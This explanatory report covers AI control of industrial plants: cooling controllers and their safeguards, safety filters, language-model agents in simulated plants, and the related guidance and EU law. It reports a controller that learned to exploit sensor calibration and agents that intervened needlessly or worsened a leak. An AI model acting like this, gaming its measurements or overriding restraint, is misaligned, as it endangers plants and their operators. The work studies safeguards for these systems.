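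Operators found that carrying out the system's recommendations took too much effort, so Google let the system control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the system reads the sensors every five minutes, predicts the effects of possible actions and sends the best permitted action to the data centre.

DeepMind and Google then adapted the method for two sites with the building equipment company Trane. One was a university campus, and the other combined shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe the calculation, which the controller repeated every five minutes:

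1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed rules.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 measurements that had limits, such as water temperatures.
3. It discarded any combination predicted to break a limit, with a larger margin where the networks disagreed more.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. In 5% of cases it tried a promising but uncertain one, to collect better data.

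Unlike textbook predictive control, which compares whole sequences of actions, this method compares single actions. The team also retrained the networks every day during the trial. A hazardous plant could hardly do the same, because each retrained version needs review.

Luo and colleagues used a more careful baseline than the earlier projects. Trane first retuned the conventional controller, and the two controllers then ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand.

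| System | Compared with | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to operators, 2016 | Operation without the advice | 40% less cooling energy |
| Direct control, 2018 | Performance before AI control | 12% at launch, about 30% after nine months |
| University campus, 2022 paper | Retuned conventional control | 9% less energy |
| Mixed-use building, 2022 paper | Retuned conventional control | 13% less energy |

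The smaller savings in the later trials do not mean the method got worse. A retuned controller leaves less room for savings, and a comparison with past performance can include the effects of other changes to the plant.

Little is public about how Google uses the system today. In January 2026, Data Centre Magazine (2026) described it as the industry's most visible deployment of machine learning, but gave only the 2016 figures. It also misreported one of them as a 15% improvement in PUE. Evans and Gao reported a 15% cut in the overhead, the part of PUE above 1. Starting from a PUE of 1.12, that cut gives about 1.10, whereas a 15% cut in PUE itself would give an impossible 0.95. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the building trials as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

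### What each safeguard guards against

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards for direct control:

| Safeguard | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates, which rule out low-confidence actions | Actions whose effects the data do not show |
| Two checks of each action, one in the cloud and one at the site | Savings made by breaking a limit, and faults in the cloud software |
| Continuous monitoring | Violations that the predictions missed |
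| Automatic change to a neutral state after a violation | A violation that continues or grows |
| Smooth transfer between controllers | Sudden changes that strain the equipment |
| Constant communication between cloud and site | A lost connection that goes unnoticed |
| Ordinary rules as a backup | Loss of the AI controller for any reason |
| Human override | Problems that operators notice and the software does not |

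Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings.

The two checks run on different computers, so one software fault is unlikely to disable both. But if a sensor reads low, both checks may approve an action that lets the temperature rise too high. They can also enforce only the limits that someone has written down, and writing them down proved difficult in the building trials. The facility managers could recognise an unacceptable situation when they saw one, but had never had to list every rule in advance. Some of their rules contradicted each other and left the AI controller with no permitted action. It then handed control back to the conventional controller, and Trane had to flip a switch before the AI could resume.

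Uncertainty estimates have a similar weakness, because the predictions of networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. In an early version of the building controller, the networks' predictions depended almost not at all on the proposed settings, because the conventional controller had rarely varied them. The team noticed this only after checking the predictions against a few dozen known relationships, such as the extra power that a second chiller needs when demand is low. As part of the fix, the team discarded the conventional controller's records, although there were about ten times as many of them as there were from the AI controller.

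The controller found a way to save energy that depended on the calibration of its sensors. The chilled water in the main pipe was supposed to be no warmer than 45°F (7.2°C), but the sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the one in the pipe. The controller learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which brought the reading in the pipe to exactly 45°F. If the sensor in the pipe was the one at fault, however, the water was too warm. If a technician recalibrated the chillers' sensors, the learned correction would be wrong until the networks had learned from new data.

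### Switching to a simple controller

Google's fallback to ordinary rules is an informal version of a general design, often called the Simplex architecture. The design combines a learned controller, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. The switch lets the learned controller run the plant as long as the simple one could still take over safely. Engineers need to verify only the simple controller and the switch, so the learned controller can be as complex as they like.

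The switch must act early enough to keep the process within its limits. For example, a tank has a level of 1.90 m and a limit of 2.00 m. In each step, one unit of net inflow (inflow minus outflow) raises the level by 0.05 m, and the model's prediction may be wrong by up to 0.02 m. If the learned controller proposes a net inflow of 3 units, the predicted level is 1.90 + 3 × 0.05 = 2.05 m, and the actual level could reach 2.07 m. A switch triggered only when the level passes 2.00 m would act too late.

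The switch therefore checks the worst case before each step. It rejects the 3 units, and the simple controller closes the inlet and opens the outlet. If that produces a net outflow of 1 unit, the level falls to between 1.83 and 1.87 m. The switch should then wait until the level is well below the limit before it returns control, or the two controllers may keep alternating.

In a formal version, engineers calculate in advance every state from which the simple controller can keep the plant within its limits. This is easy for one tank but can become impractical for a plant with dozens of interacting temperatures, pressures and flows. Switching is also crude, because a proposal that is slightly too large triggers a complete change of controller.

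### The smallest safe correction

A safety filter corrects the proposed action and leaves the learned controller in charge. The predictive version, from Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, uses the same kind of planning as predictive control but with a different aim. Let a be the proposed action and v₀, v₁, …, vₙ₋₁ the filter's own plan. The filter minimises

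‖v₀ − a‖

which is the size of the change to the proposed action. The plan has to meet these conditions:

- The predicted states follow from the model: xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, vᵢ), starting from the measured state x₀.
- Every input and state stays within its limits, with a safety margin for model error.
- The last state, xₙ, lies in a safe set S, where a known simple controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely.

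Only v₀ goes to the plant. The filter passes the proposed action on unchanged if a safe plan can follow it, and otherwise chooses the closest action for which one can. If the filter finds no new full-length plan at the next step, it can use the rest of the old one, adjusted to the latest measurement, and the simple controller takes over when that plan ends. The filter doesn't have to calculate all the safe states in advance because it needs only one safe path from the plant's current state.

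For the tank, the largest net inflow v that is safe for one step satisfies

1.90 + 0.05v + 0.02 ≤ 2.00

so v can be at most 1.6. The filter cuts the proposed 3 units to 1.6, and the level ends up between 1.96 and 2.00 m.

This action is safe only if the tank can drain at the next step. Suppose the level has reached 2.00 m. Even with inflow and outflow exactly balanced, the model error could add another 0.02 m. To rule that out, v must satisfy

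2.00 + 0.05v + 0.02 ≤ 2.00

which gives v ≤ −0.4. The outflow has to exceed the inflow by at least 0.4 units.

If the outlet valve is slow and can do no more than balance the inflow during the next step, the filter must keep 0.02 m in reserve, so it cuts the proposal to 1.2 units, which takes the level to 1.98 m at most. If the outflow can never exceed the inflow, no action is safe indefinitely, because the level could rise by 0.02 m in every step and pass the limit on the sixth. A filter that checked only the next step would approve 1.6 units in all three cases.

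Wabersich and Zeilinger tested their filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging to upright without overshooting by more than 5 degrees. The learning controller broke this limit without the filter, but with it the pendulum reached the top in eight attempts without a violation. The filter intervened less often as its model improved.

A filter enforces only the limits its designers give it. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) simulated a month of heating in a building under an agreement to adjust its electricity use at the grid operator's request. With the filter, the learned controller met every request. But room temperatures deviated from the comfortable range by a total of 103.6 degree-hours, compared with 97.1 under simple rules, because the filter did not guarantee comfort.

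### When the guarantee fails

The mathematical guarantee depends on three assumptions, and the tank shows what happens when each is false.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Result after the filter allows 1.6 units |
|---|---|---|
| The model error stays within its bound | Foam makes the level rise 0.06 m more than predicted | The level reaches 2.04 m |
| The sensors work | The sensor reads 1.90 m when the level is 2.00 m | The level reaches 2.06 to 2.10 m |
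| The fallback is available | The outlet valve jams before the next step | The tank cannot drain, and the level may pass 2.00 m |

The bound on model error is the hardest to justify for a learned model. Engineers might choose 0.02 m because it was the largest error in a year of records. But if the level never rose above 1.80 m during that year, they can't tell from the records how large the error would be at 1.95 m. The filter matters most near the limits, where a well-run plant has the least data.

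Wabersich and Zeilinger address this by restricting the backup plans to conditions in which the model is reliable enough. Safety then depends on the estimate of reliability, which also comes from data. Another solution is to use a simpler model for the filter than for the controller. In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026), the controller was trained on a learned model of the machine, while the filter used a formula for how the machine responds under that controller, with a generous margin for error. A mistake in the learned model is then less likely to affect both the controller and the filter.

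A small breach of the bound can also stop the filter from working. Once the tank is at 2.04 m, every plan starts outside the permitted range, so the optimisation has no solution. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) added a recovery method that temporarily allows violations and steers the plant back within its limits. Recovery does not undo the effects of the violation, such as liquid that has already spilled if 2.00 m is the rim of the tank.

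Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) write in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* that industry needs a safety filter with a predictable calculation time and a simple way to adjust how early it intervenes, as well as proof that it respects the limits. Their filter has a single setting for this adjustment. They also trained a faster approximation for use when computing time is limited, but the guarantee applies only to the exact calculation.

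A filter therefore cannot replace a separate high-level trip, which needs no prediction and still works when the filter's model is wrong. The filter can, however, reduce how often the trip acts.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent field result also comes from a data centre. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller entirely on past records, using a learned model of how heat moves through the server room. They built one physical principle into the model, which helps when the records cover few situations. The controller ran the air-cooling units of a large commercial data centre for a total of 2,000 hours, using 14 to 21% less cooling energy without breaking any safety or operating limit.

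The calculation used for the Yokkaichi column shows that 2,000 hours without a violation are still compatible with a rate of one violation every 28 days, at 95% confidence. The training also discouraged high temperatures only through penalties. Because violations were unacceptable at the commercial site, the researchers compared their method with others on a small test system of 22 servers and one cooling unit.

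Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, report up to 4.09% less energy use with no violations in a detailed simulation of a real data centre. Its estimates of the cooling plant's power differed from measurements by 1.86% on average, so a saving of about 4% needs confirmation on the real equipment. The researchers recommend testing each controller in such a simulation before it runs the plant.

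The wheeled loader is the clearest recent test of a predictive safety filter on a real machine. Its developers ran the learned controller and the filter together under construction-site conditions, without retraining the controller for the real machine. But a loader can usually stop when something goes wrong, so a safe way to continue is much easier to find than in a reactor that keeps producing heat. For cooling, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real installations.

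In industry surveys cited by Zhang and colleagues, the share of data centre operators who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. The researchers attribute the decline largely to growing awareness that AI can add new points of failure and that its decisions are hard to understand.

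## AI assistants and agents in the control room

When a pump fails or the cooling supply drops out, operators have to find the cause and choose a response, whatever kind of controller the plant has. Anomaly detectors can help by flagging departures from the plant's normal pattern, and language models by explaining alarms, suggesting causes and proposing actions. In some experiments, AI agents also carry out the actions. An agent uses a language model to choose a series of actions and performs them through software tools.

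### Alarm floods and the time to respond

In July 1994, a lightning strike upset the process at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. For several hours, operators received more than one alarm every two to three seconds, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Several operators failed to notice that a vessel was filling with liquid. In the 11 minutes before it overfilled and the plant exploded, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms. Britain's Health and Safety Executive reports in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that the control system showed one control valve as open when it was shut.

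HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* recommends that every alarm have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. The pressure vessel has an alarm at 12 bar and a trip at 14 bar. If the pressure rises by a quarter of a bar per minute, the operator has eight minutes between them. Noticing the alarm might take one minute, finding the cause three, and stopping the pump one, and the pressure might need another minute to level off. That leaves two minutes, which the operator could easily lose to other alarms.

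An alarm and the operator's response can count as a protection layer. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a plant that claims a risk reduction factor of up to 10 has to give the alarm extra documentation, training and testing. If the plant claims more than 10, the alarm, the operator and the equipment they use are part of a safety instrumented system. A factor of 10 would cut the demands on the vessel's trip from 0.1 to 0.01 a year, and the risk of rupture from 4.4 to 0.44 in a million.

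Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* requires a protection layer that relies on an operator to be independent of the accident's cause, fast enough, practised and tested. It notes that human error rates are hard to measure at a site, which is one reason some companies give operators no credit as a protection layer.

An assistant that interprets alarms becomes part of the alarm protection layer. If the control system's pressure sensor sticks at 9 bar and an alarm with its own sensor sounds at 12 bar, an assistant that relies on the control system's data may conclude that the alarm is false, and the separate sensor is then of little use.

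### Detectors and explanations

Many anomaly detectors use principal component analysis, which finds the patterns in which a plant's measurements normally move together. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, trained such a detector on 42 signals from a simulated chemical plant in normal operation. For each new set of readings z, it calculates two numbers:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + …

Q = ‖z − ẑ‖²

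t₁, t₂ and so on measure how strongly each pattern is present, and each λ is the usual variance of that pattern. ẑ is the set of readings rebuilt from the patterns alone. T² is large when the plant has moved unusually far along familiar patterns, and Q is large when the readings no longer follow their usual relationships to one another. The vessel's stuck sensor would raise Q, because 9 bar is an ordinary pressure but is inconsistent with a running pump and a closed outlet valve.

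In four tests, the detector confirmed a failed pump, a loss of cooling and a biased pressure sensor within two minutes, and a gradual loss of valve capacity in 8.5 minutes. The Q statistic responded to the biased sensor almost immediately, and the T² statistic responded about half an hour later.

A detector raises the alert but does not identify the cause. Across 20 fault scenarios, fixed rules ranked a true fault first in 14, GPT-5 nano in 15 and GPT-5 mini in 18. All three methods had a true fault in their top three every time, so a short list of possible faults would be more reliable than a single answer.

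AI assistants in control rooms can give operators diagnoses and advice. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a control-room experiment with a simulated formaldehyde plant, in which a suggestion box showed the likely cause of a failure and the procedure to follow before the alarm sounded. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a GPT-4o assistant that explains a reactor test rig's readings and recommends actions, such as moving control rods in steps of 5% with 30-second pauses. Its developers conclude that it can improve operators' decisions. Their evidence includes correctly quoted readings and specific instructions, which are useful but give little indication of what operators would do with the advice.

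*Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) judges that language models in control rooms currently work best as backup assistants. Controlled tests provide some support for this caution.

### A language model on top of a better tool

An assistant may receive a diagnosis from a specialised tool and combine it with its own reading of the data. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) measured whether this helps. The main test used 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a benchmark since 1993. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had to choose among six conditions. The specialised tool was a simple statistical classifier.

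| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.67% |
| Language models, given the tool's answer | 77.43% |
| Tool alone | 83.33% |
| Perfect choice between the two separate answers | 92.76% |

The models were more accurate with the tool than without it, but less accurate than the tool alone. They mostly erred by ignoring the tool when it was right. In 295 cases the tool was right and the model had been wrong, and the model failed to correct itself in 140 of them. In the 99 cases where the tool was wrong and the model had been right, the model gave up its correct answer 15 times. Explicitly instructing the models to weigh the two sources did not close the gap with the tool alone.

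Kim chose a tool that made enough mistakes for the comparison to be informative, so the size of the gap would differ with another tool. Even so, an operator should see the tool's own diagnosis next to the assistant's, and a supplier who claims an improvement should compare the assistant with both the tool and the unaided model.

### Agents that respond to faults

Vyas and Mercangöz at Imperial College London also let language models act, in a simulated acetone plant with eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions. The agent can change setpoints, adjust production and start standby pumps, but it cannot bypass a safety function. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop, nearly always triggered by a safety function.

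The researchers compared several ways to check an action before it reached the plant. A second language model could judge it, or a simulation could predict the next 30 minutes. Fixed rules could require the agent to cite real measurements, name the hazard and follow the written procedure. The table shows the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios.

| Check | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
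|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second language model | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Even an unchecked agent prevented most of the stops, and each prevented stop usually means one fewer demand on the safety system. The checks made little difference except for the smallest model. Whenever a single pump failed, that model started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes if it had the rules but did nothing if it had no check, so the rules may have helped mainly by giving it a form to fill in.

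The checks were more valuable when GPT-5 nano had more freedom to act. In another series, it could act every five minutes for as long as the fault lasted. The plant stopped nine times without a check, 11 times with a second language model as the check, five times with the simulation and five times with the rules.

An agent can make a fault worse. In one case, a drum in the distillation section was leaking, and the unchecked agent lowered the drum's target liquid level. The control loop then drew off more liquid, and the plant stopped after 23 minutes instead of 46. In follow-up trials on difficult cases, extra information about the plant did not reliably prevent such mistakes.

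In the four scenarios where cooling failed, no single action the researchers tried kept the plant within its limits. Rewarding an agent for avoiding stops would encourage it to keep trying, even though a controlled shutdown is the right response.

These results come from one run per combination, and all four models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The simulation check also used an exact copy of the plant, which would not be available for a real plant. The simulated clock stopped while the agent was deciding. The failure of the reflux pump, which returns liquid to the top of the column, stopped the plant in about seven minutes. With the simulation check, Mistral 7B took an average of 6.75 minutes per decision, so on a real plant its answer would probably have come too late.

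### When the right response is to wait

Khalid Alhazmi of the chemical company SABIC tested newer reasoning models on the Tennessee Eastman process in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026). Each model supervised 39 simulated 48-hour runs. It could change setpoints, switch on existing control functions, run approved procedures or shut the plant down. In 15 of the runs, the basic control loops could handle the disturbance alone, so the correct response was to do nothing.

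| Supervisor | Trips in 39 runs | Needless interventions in 15 runs | Correct final diagnosis | Average production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, basic loops only | 15 | 0 | – | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Scripted rules | 0 | 4 | 8% | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 67% | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 69% | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 38% | 1,001 |
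| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 64% | 1,058 |

The models prevented nearly all the trips that occurred with the basic loops alone, but full conventional control prevented all of them and achieved higher production. A short list of scripted rules also prevented every trip but almost never identified the cause, so trip counts are a poor measure of whether a supervisor understands the plant. The models were better than the rules mainly at identifying causes.

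The agents' main weakness was acting when no action was needed. They did so in 40 of 60 such runs, even though the instructions urged restraint and a forecast showed what would happen if they waited. In one of these runs, GLM-5.2 took five actions within six hours. Each had passed a simulation that looked six hours ahead, but together they caused a slow oscillation that emptied a vessel and tripped the plant at hour 16.5. The simulation tested only one action at a time, so it could not catch a harmful sequence.

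Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort had 39 successful runs both with the checks and with all of them removed. This is a good result for the model, but it means the experiment provides no evidence that the checks would catch its mistakes. Alhazmi recommends a fixed rule that blocks any intervention while the forecast stays within limits, but in a pilot test such a rule cut the share of time that DeepSeek-V4-Flash could run the plant without handing over to an operator from 100% to 41%.

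### How advice weakens the operator's layer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that check software, summarises research on this bias in people. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, and in an error of omission, they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The paper reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

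The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. The extra work matters in a control room because accepting a suggestion usually takes one click, and an operator in an alarm flood has little effort to spare.

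People can also trust advice too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Neither experiment tested plant operators, who have more training and more at stake. But both errors weaken a protection layer, because an operator who rejects a correct warning leaves the hazard in place, just as one who accepts wrong advice does.

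A calculation shows how good advice can still do harm. Suppose an operator without an assistant fails to respond correctly to one alarm in 10, the most that a factor of 10 allows. An assistant is right in 80% of cases, and the operator then fails only 2% of the time. In the other 20%, the wrong advice misleads the operator half the time:

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.116

The operator now fails more often than before, so the factor of 10 is no longer justified. The same assistant improves the layer only if its wrong advice misleads the operator in fewer than 42% of cases. The result also depends on which alarms the assistant gets wrong. An assistant that is right about every routine alarm but wrong about rare, dangerous ones would have high average accuracy and still make the layer ineffective.

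One remedy is to have the operator record a diagnosis before seeing the assistant's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that deciding first reduces over-reliance, though it takes time that an operator may not have. A plant can also test an operator with the assistant in a training simulator. If the operator handles about 29 different simulated alarms without a failure, the plant can conclude with 95% confidence that the two together fail less than one time in 10, provided that the assistant gives wrong advice as often as it would in a real emergency. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a suitable setting for power grids, a replica control room in which experienced operators work with a machine-learning recommender.

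### An agent that restarts live equipment

An attacker inside a plant's network can act faster than people can investigate. Duc Huy Le and Rolf Stadler of KTH Royal Institute of Technology have trained an agent to respond to attacks by restarting computers and controllers. The agent uses reinforcement learning, like the controller at Yokkaichi, and contains no language model.

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) used a small network with three supervisory computers and two PLCs that each control a water tank. The agent cannot see the attacker. Every 30 seconds it receives six packet counts: one for traffic between the network's zones, one for each supervisory computer and one for each PLC. It can then do nothing, reset one supervisory computer, reset the process at one tank, or reset everything. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its password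 and network address.

To interpret the counts, the agent keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them after every interval. If an intruder controls a certain computer in 100 of the guesses, the agent puts the probability of that at 20%. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the updates depend on a model of how the attacker behaves, which a defender would not normally have.

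The researchers ran attacks on a software replica of the network and recorded 40,000 intervals, or 14 days of traffic. They used the recordings to set realistic packet counts in a faster simulator, where the agent trained on 50,000 attacks per run. They then tested the agent on the replica against three types of attacker, with 20 attacks of 50 minutes each. One type went straight for the tanks, another explored the network first, and the third avoided equipment that the agent had just reset. The agent performed almost as well as an agent that could see everything the attacker did.

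"Well" here means a low total cost, according to a price list that the researchers chose:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Resetting one supervisory computer | 2 |
| Resetting one tank process | 3 |
| Resetting everything | 12 |
| Intruder ready to control the tanks from one computer | 3.5 per interval |
| Tank process under attack | 10 per interval |

These prices determine how readily the agent restarts a healthy process. Suppose p is the probability that a tank process is under attack, and a restart would prevent k more intervals of damage. In a simplified calculation, the restart pays off when

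10 × p × k > 3

The agent needs to be more than 30% sure of an attack if the restart would prevent only one interval of damage, but 3% is enough if it would prevent ten intervals (five minutes). At exactly 3%, 97 out of 100 restarts would interrupt a process that nobody had attacked.

Every wrong restart has a penalty of 3 in this model, but in a real plant the harm depends on the state of the process. A short restart of the PLC on the pressure vessel may do no harm at a steady 10 bar. At 13 bar, with the outlet valve closed while the PLC reboots, it could cause a demand on the trip. If the agent wrongly restarted this PLC once a month and one of these restarts in ten caused a demand, the vessel would have 1.3 demands a year instead of 0.1. Its risk of rupture would rise from about 4 to 39 in a million per year, almost four times the target.

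Le and Stadler state that their work does not yet consider operational safety, and they plan to add safety constraints on an industrial test system. They also have not studied whether the agent would work on other networks or against other attacks. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) varied the layout of a computer network in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. Learned agents defended the network better than fixed rules overall and came closest to human operators' performance, but the test measured harm as lost access to computers and involved no physical process.

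### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published joint advice on such systems. They included the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) concerns operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and move physical equipment. It has four principles:

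1. Understand AI. Owners should know its particular risks, such as invented answers and models that go out of date, and train their staff to check its output with other instruments or their own senses.
2. Consider whether OT needs AI at all. An established technology may do the job, and owners should find out what AI their suppliers have built into equipment and be able to switch it off.
3. Establish governance and assurance. Someone has to be responsible for each AI system, and engineers should test it away from the live plant first.
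4. Build in oversight and failsafe practices. Owners should log what the AI does, set limits for its behaviour and plan for its failure.

The agencies sort AI uses by the levels of the Purdue model, a standard way to divide an industrial network into layers:

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small trained models that detect anomalies or help maintain a safe state |
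| 2 | Control systems and operator screens for one process | Early signs of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work, and analysis of exported plant data |

In this scheme, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. The language-model agents in the Imperial College and SABIC experiments, however, would change setpoints at levels 2 or 3. The KTH agent would restart controllers at level 1.

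CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system and the AI system has no permanent connection back into the plant. An assistant for the pressure vessel would receive copies of the readings, and its advice would appear on a separate screen. An intruder who took over the assistant could mislead the operator but could not move a valve. This arrangement is enough for explaining alarms and finding causes. An agent that changes setpoints needs a path into the plant, so an owner who uses such an agent gives up part of this protection.

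For AI that controls equipment directly, the agencies recommend limiting operation without a human in the loop. They also want a fallback to conventional automation or manual control, and limits that automatically trigger the fallback. Manual control works as a fallback only if operators still have the skills for it, and the agencies warn that people who depend on AI may lose them.

Their firmest position is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their reasons are that the models are unreliable and invent information. Later experiments fit this advice, because models that prevent most plant stops still sometimes cause one. But the experiments do not show that language models must stay out of the control room. A model makes an operating decision when it proposes starting a standby pump, with an independent trip as backup, but it makes a safety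 decision when it decides whether the 14 bar trip may stay switched off during maintenance.

### Is human approval enough?

Operator approval of an agent's proposals is more useful for slow problems, such as the three trips in Alhazmi's experiment, which came between 11 and 22 hours into the runs. Critics argue that approval is too slow. In the simulated acetone plant, a failed reflux pump leaves seven minutes to respond, and an operator who also has to read and judge an agent's proposal may need most of that time. For such fast failures, a conventional rule can start a standby pump immediately without a language model, and engineers can test that rule completely.

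A harder objection is that operator approval may not catch mistakes. An operator who has accepted a hundred good suggestions will probably accept the next one with little thought. Even a careful operator might have approved each of the five actions that emptied the vessel, because each looked reasonable by itself. A plant therefore needs evidence that approval works. It can record how often operators reject proposals and how long they take to decide, and it can include proposals known to be wrong in simulator training. If operators reject almost none of those, the plant should give their approval no credit in its risk calculation.

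The guidance is voluntary and creates no penalties. Owners can make parts of it binding through contracts, for example by requiring suppliers to disclose AI functions and report cases of dangerous advice. Existing rules still apply. In Britain, HSE inspectors already check whether an operator's response justifies the risk reduction that a plant claims for it. If an AI assistant alters that response, what the plant has to show inspectors also changes.

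## European machinery law and its 2026 amendment

Anyone who sells a machine in the European Union must meet binding safety rules, and from 20 January 2027 those rules will address machine learning directly. On that date *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. The regulation covers powered equipment with at least one moving part, from a circular saw to a production line, and safety components sold separately. Such a component can be pure software, provided that it is meant to reduce a risk and the machine can run without it.

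### Who assesses the machine

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves and then attach the CE marking to declare that the product meets the rules. For some products they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated. The body can examine a sample of the design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or check each unit.

| Product | Who assesses it |
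|---|---|
| Most machines | The manufacturer |
| Part B of the regulation's first annex, such as hand-loaded metal presses, devices that detect people and safety logic units | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
| Part A of the same annex, including safety systems that learn | Always a notified body |

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has officially listed. Products that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

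Part A has only six categories. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components, and safety systems built into machines, that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". In the law's recitals, the European Union justifies the strict treatment by these systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connections to other systems. A category also belongs in Part A if it presents a serious risk and the methods for assessing that risk are uncertain. Learned safety functions fit that description well, since ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives no accuracy thresholds for them.

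### Does a fixed network "evolve"?

The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. The obvious case is a system that keeps learning after it is sold, but most industrial neural networks stop learning before installation. A recital exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A fixed neural network meets the first condition but hardly meets the second, because no programmer wrote its rules.

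If the term covers only systems that learn in use, it covers almost no system that follows TR 5469, which rules out learning during operation wherever an AI component can affect a safety function. The certification company Intertek (2025) favours a broader reading, in which a system trained before the sale can still count. The reasons given in the recitals support the broader reading, because a network is just as opaque after its training ends. But the regulation requires manufacturers to assess the "intended evolution" of such behaviour after the sale, which suggests the lawmakers had continued learning in mind.

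The Commission's official guide could clarify the point, although it will not be binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission released four chapters of the official guide in November 2026, including ones on cybersecurity and seat restraints. In October the editorial group had not fully approved its draft on AI safety functions.

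### What a control system that learns may do

The essential requirements, which every machine has to meet, include several rules for control systems that learn or act with some autonomy:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise later as the behaviour evolves in the intended way.
- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
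- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- The system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

Every machine must also have a log that shows each uploaded version of its safety software for five years after the upload. If sensor data control safety-related operations, the manufacturer must document the system's limitations, its data, and how it was developed, tested and validated.

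The rule on movement space is the easiest to show compliance with. A conventional limiter can keep a robot arm inside its cell whatever the arm has learned, and an engineer can test the limiter completely. The ban on hazardous changes is much harder to meet because the manufacturer has to know in advance which changes are hazardous. The regulation doesn't set a maximum failure probability or a minimum accuracy, so manufacturers have to take these figures from standards.

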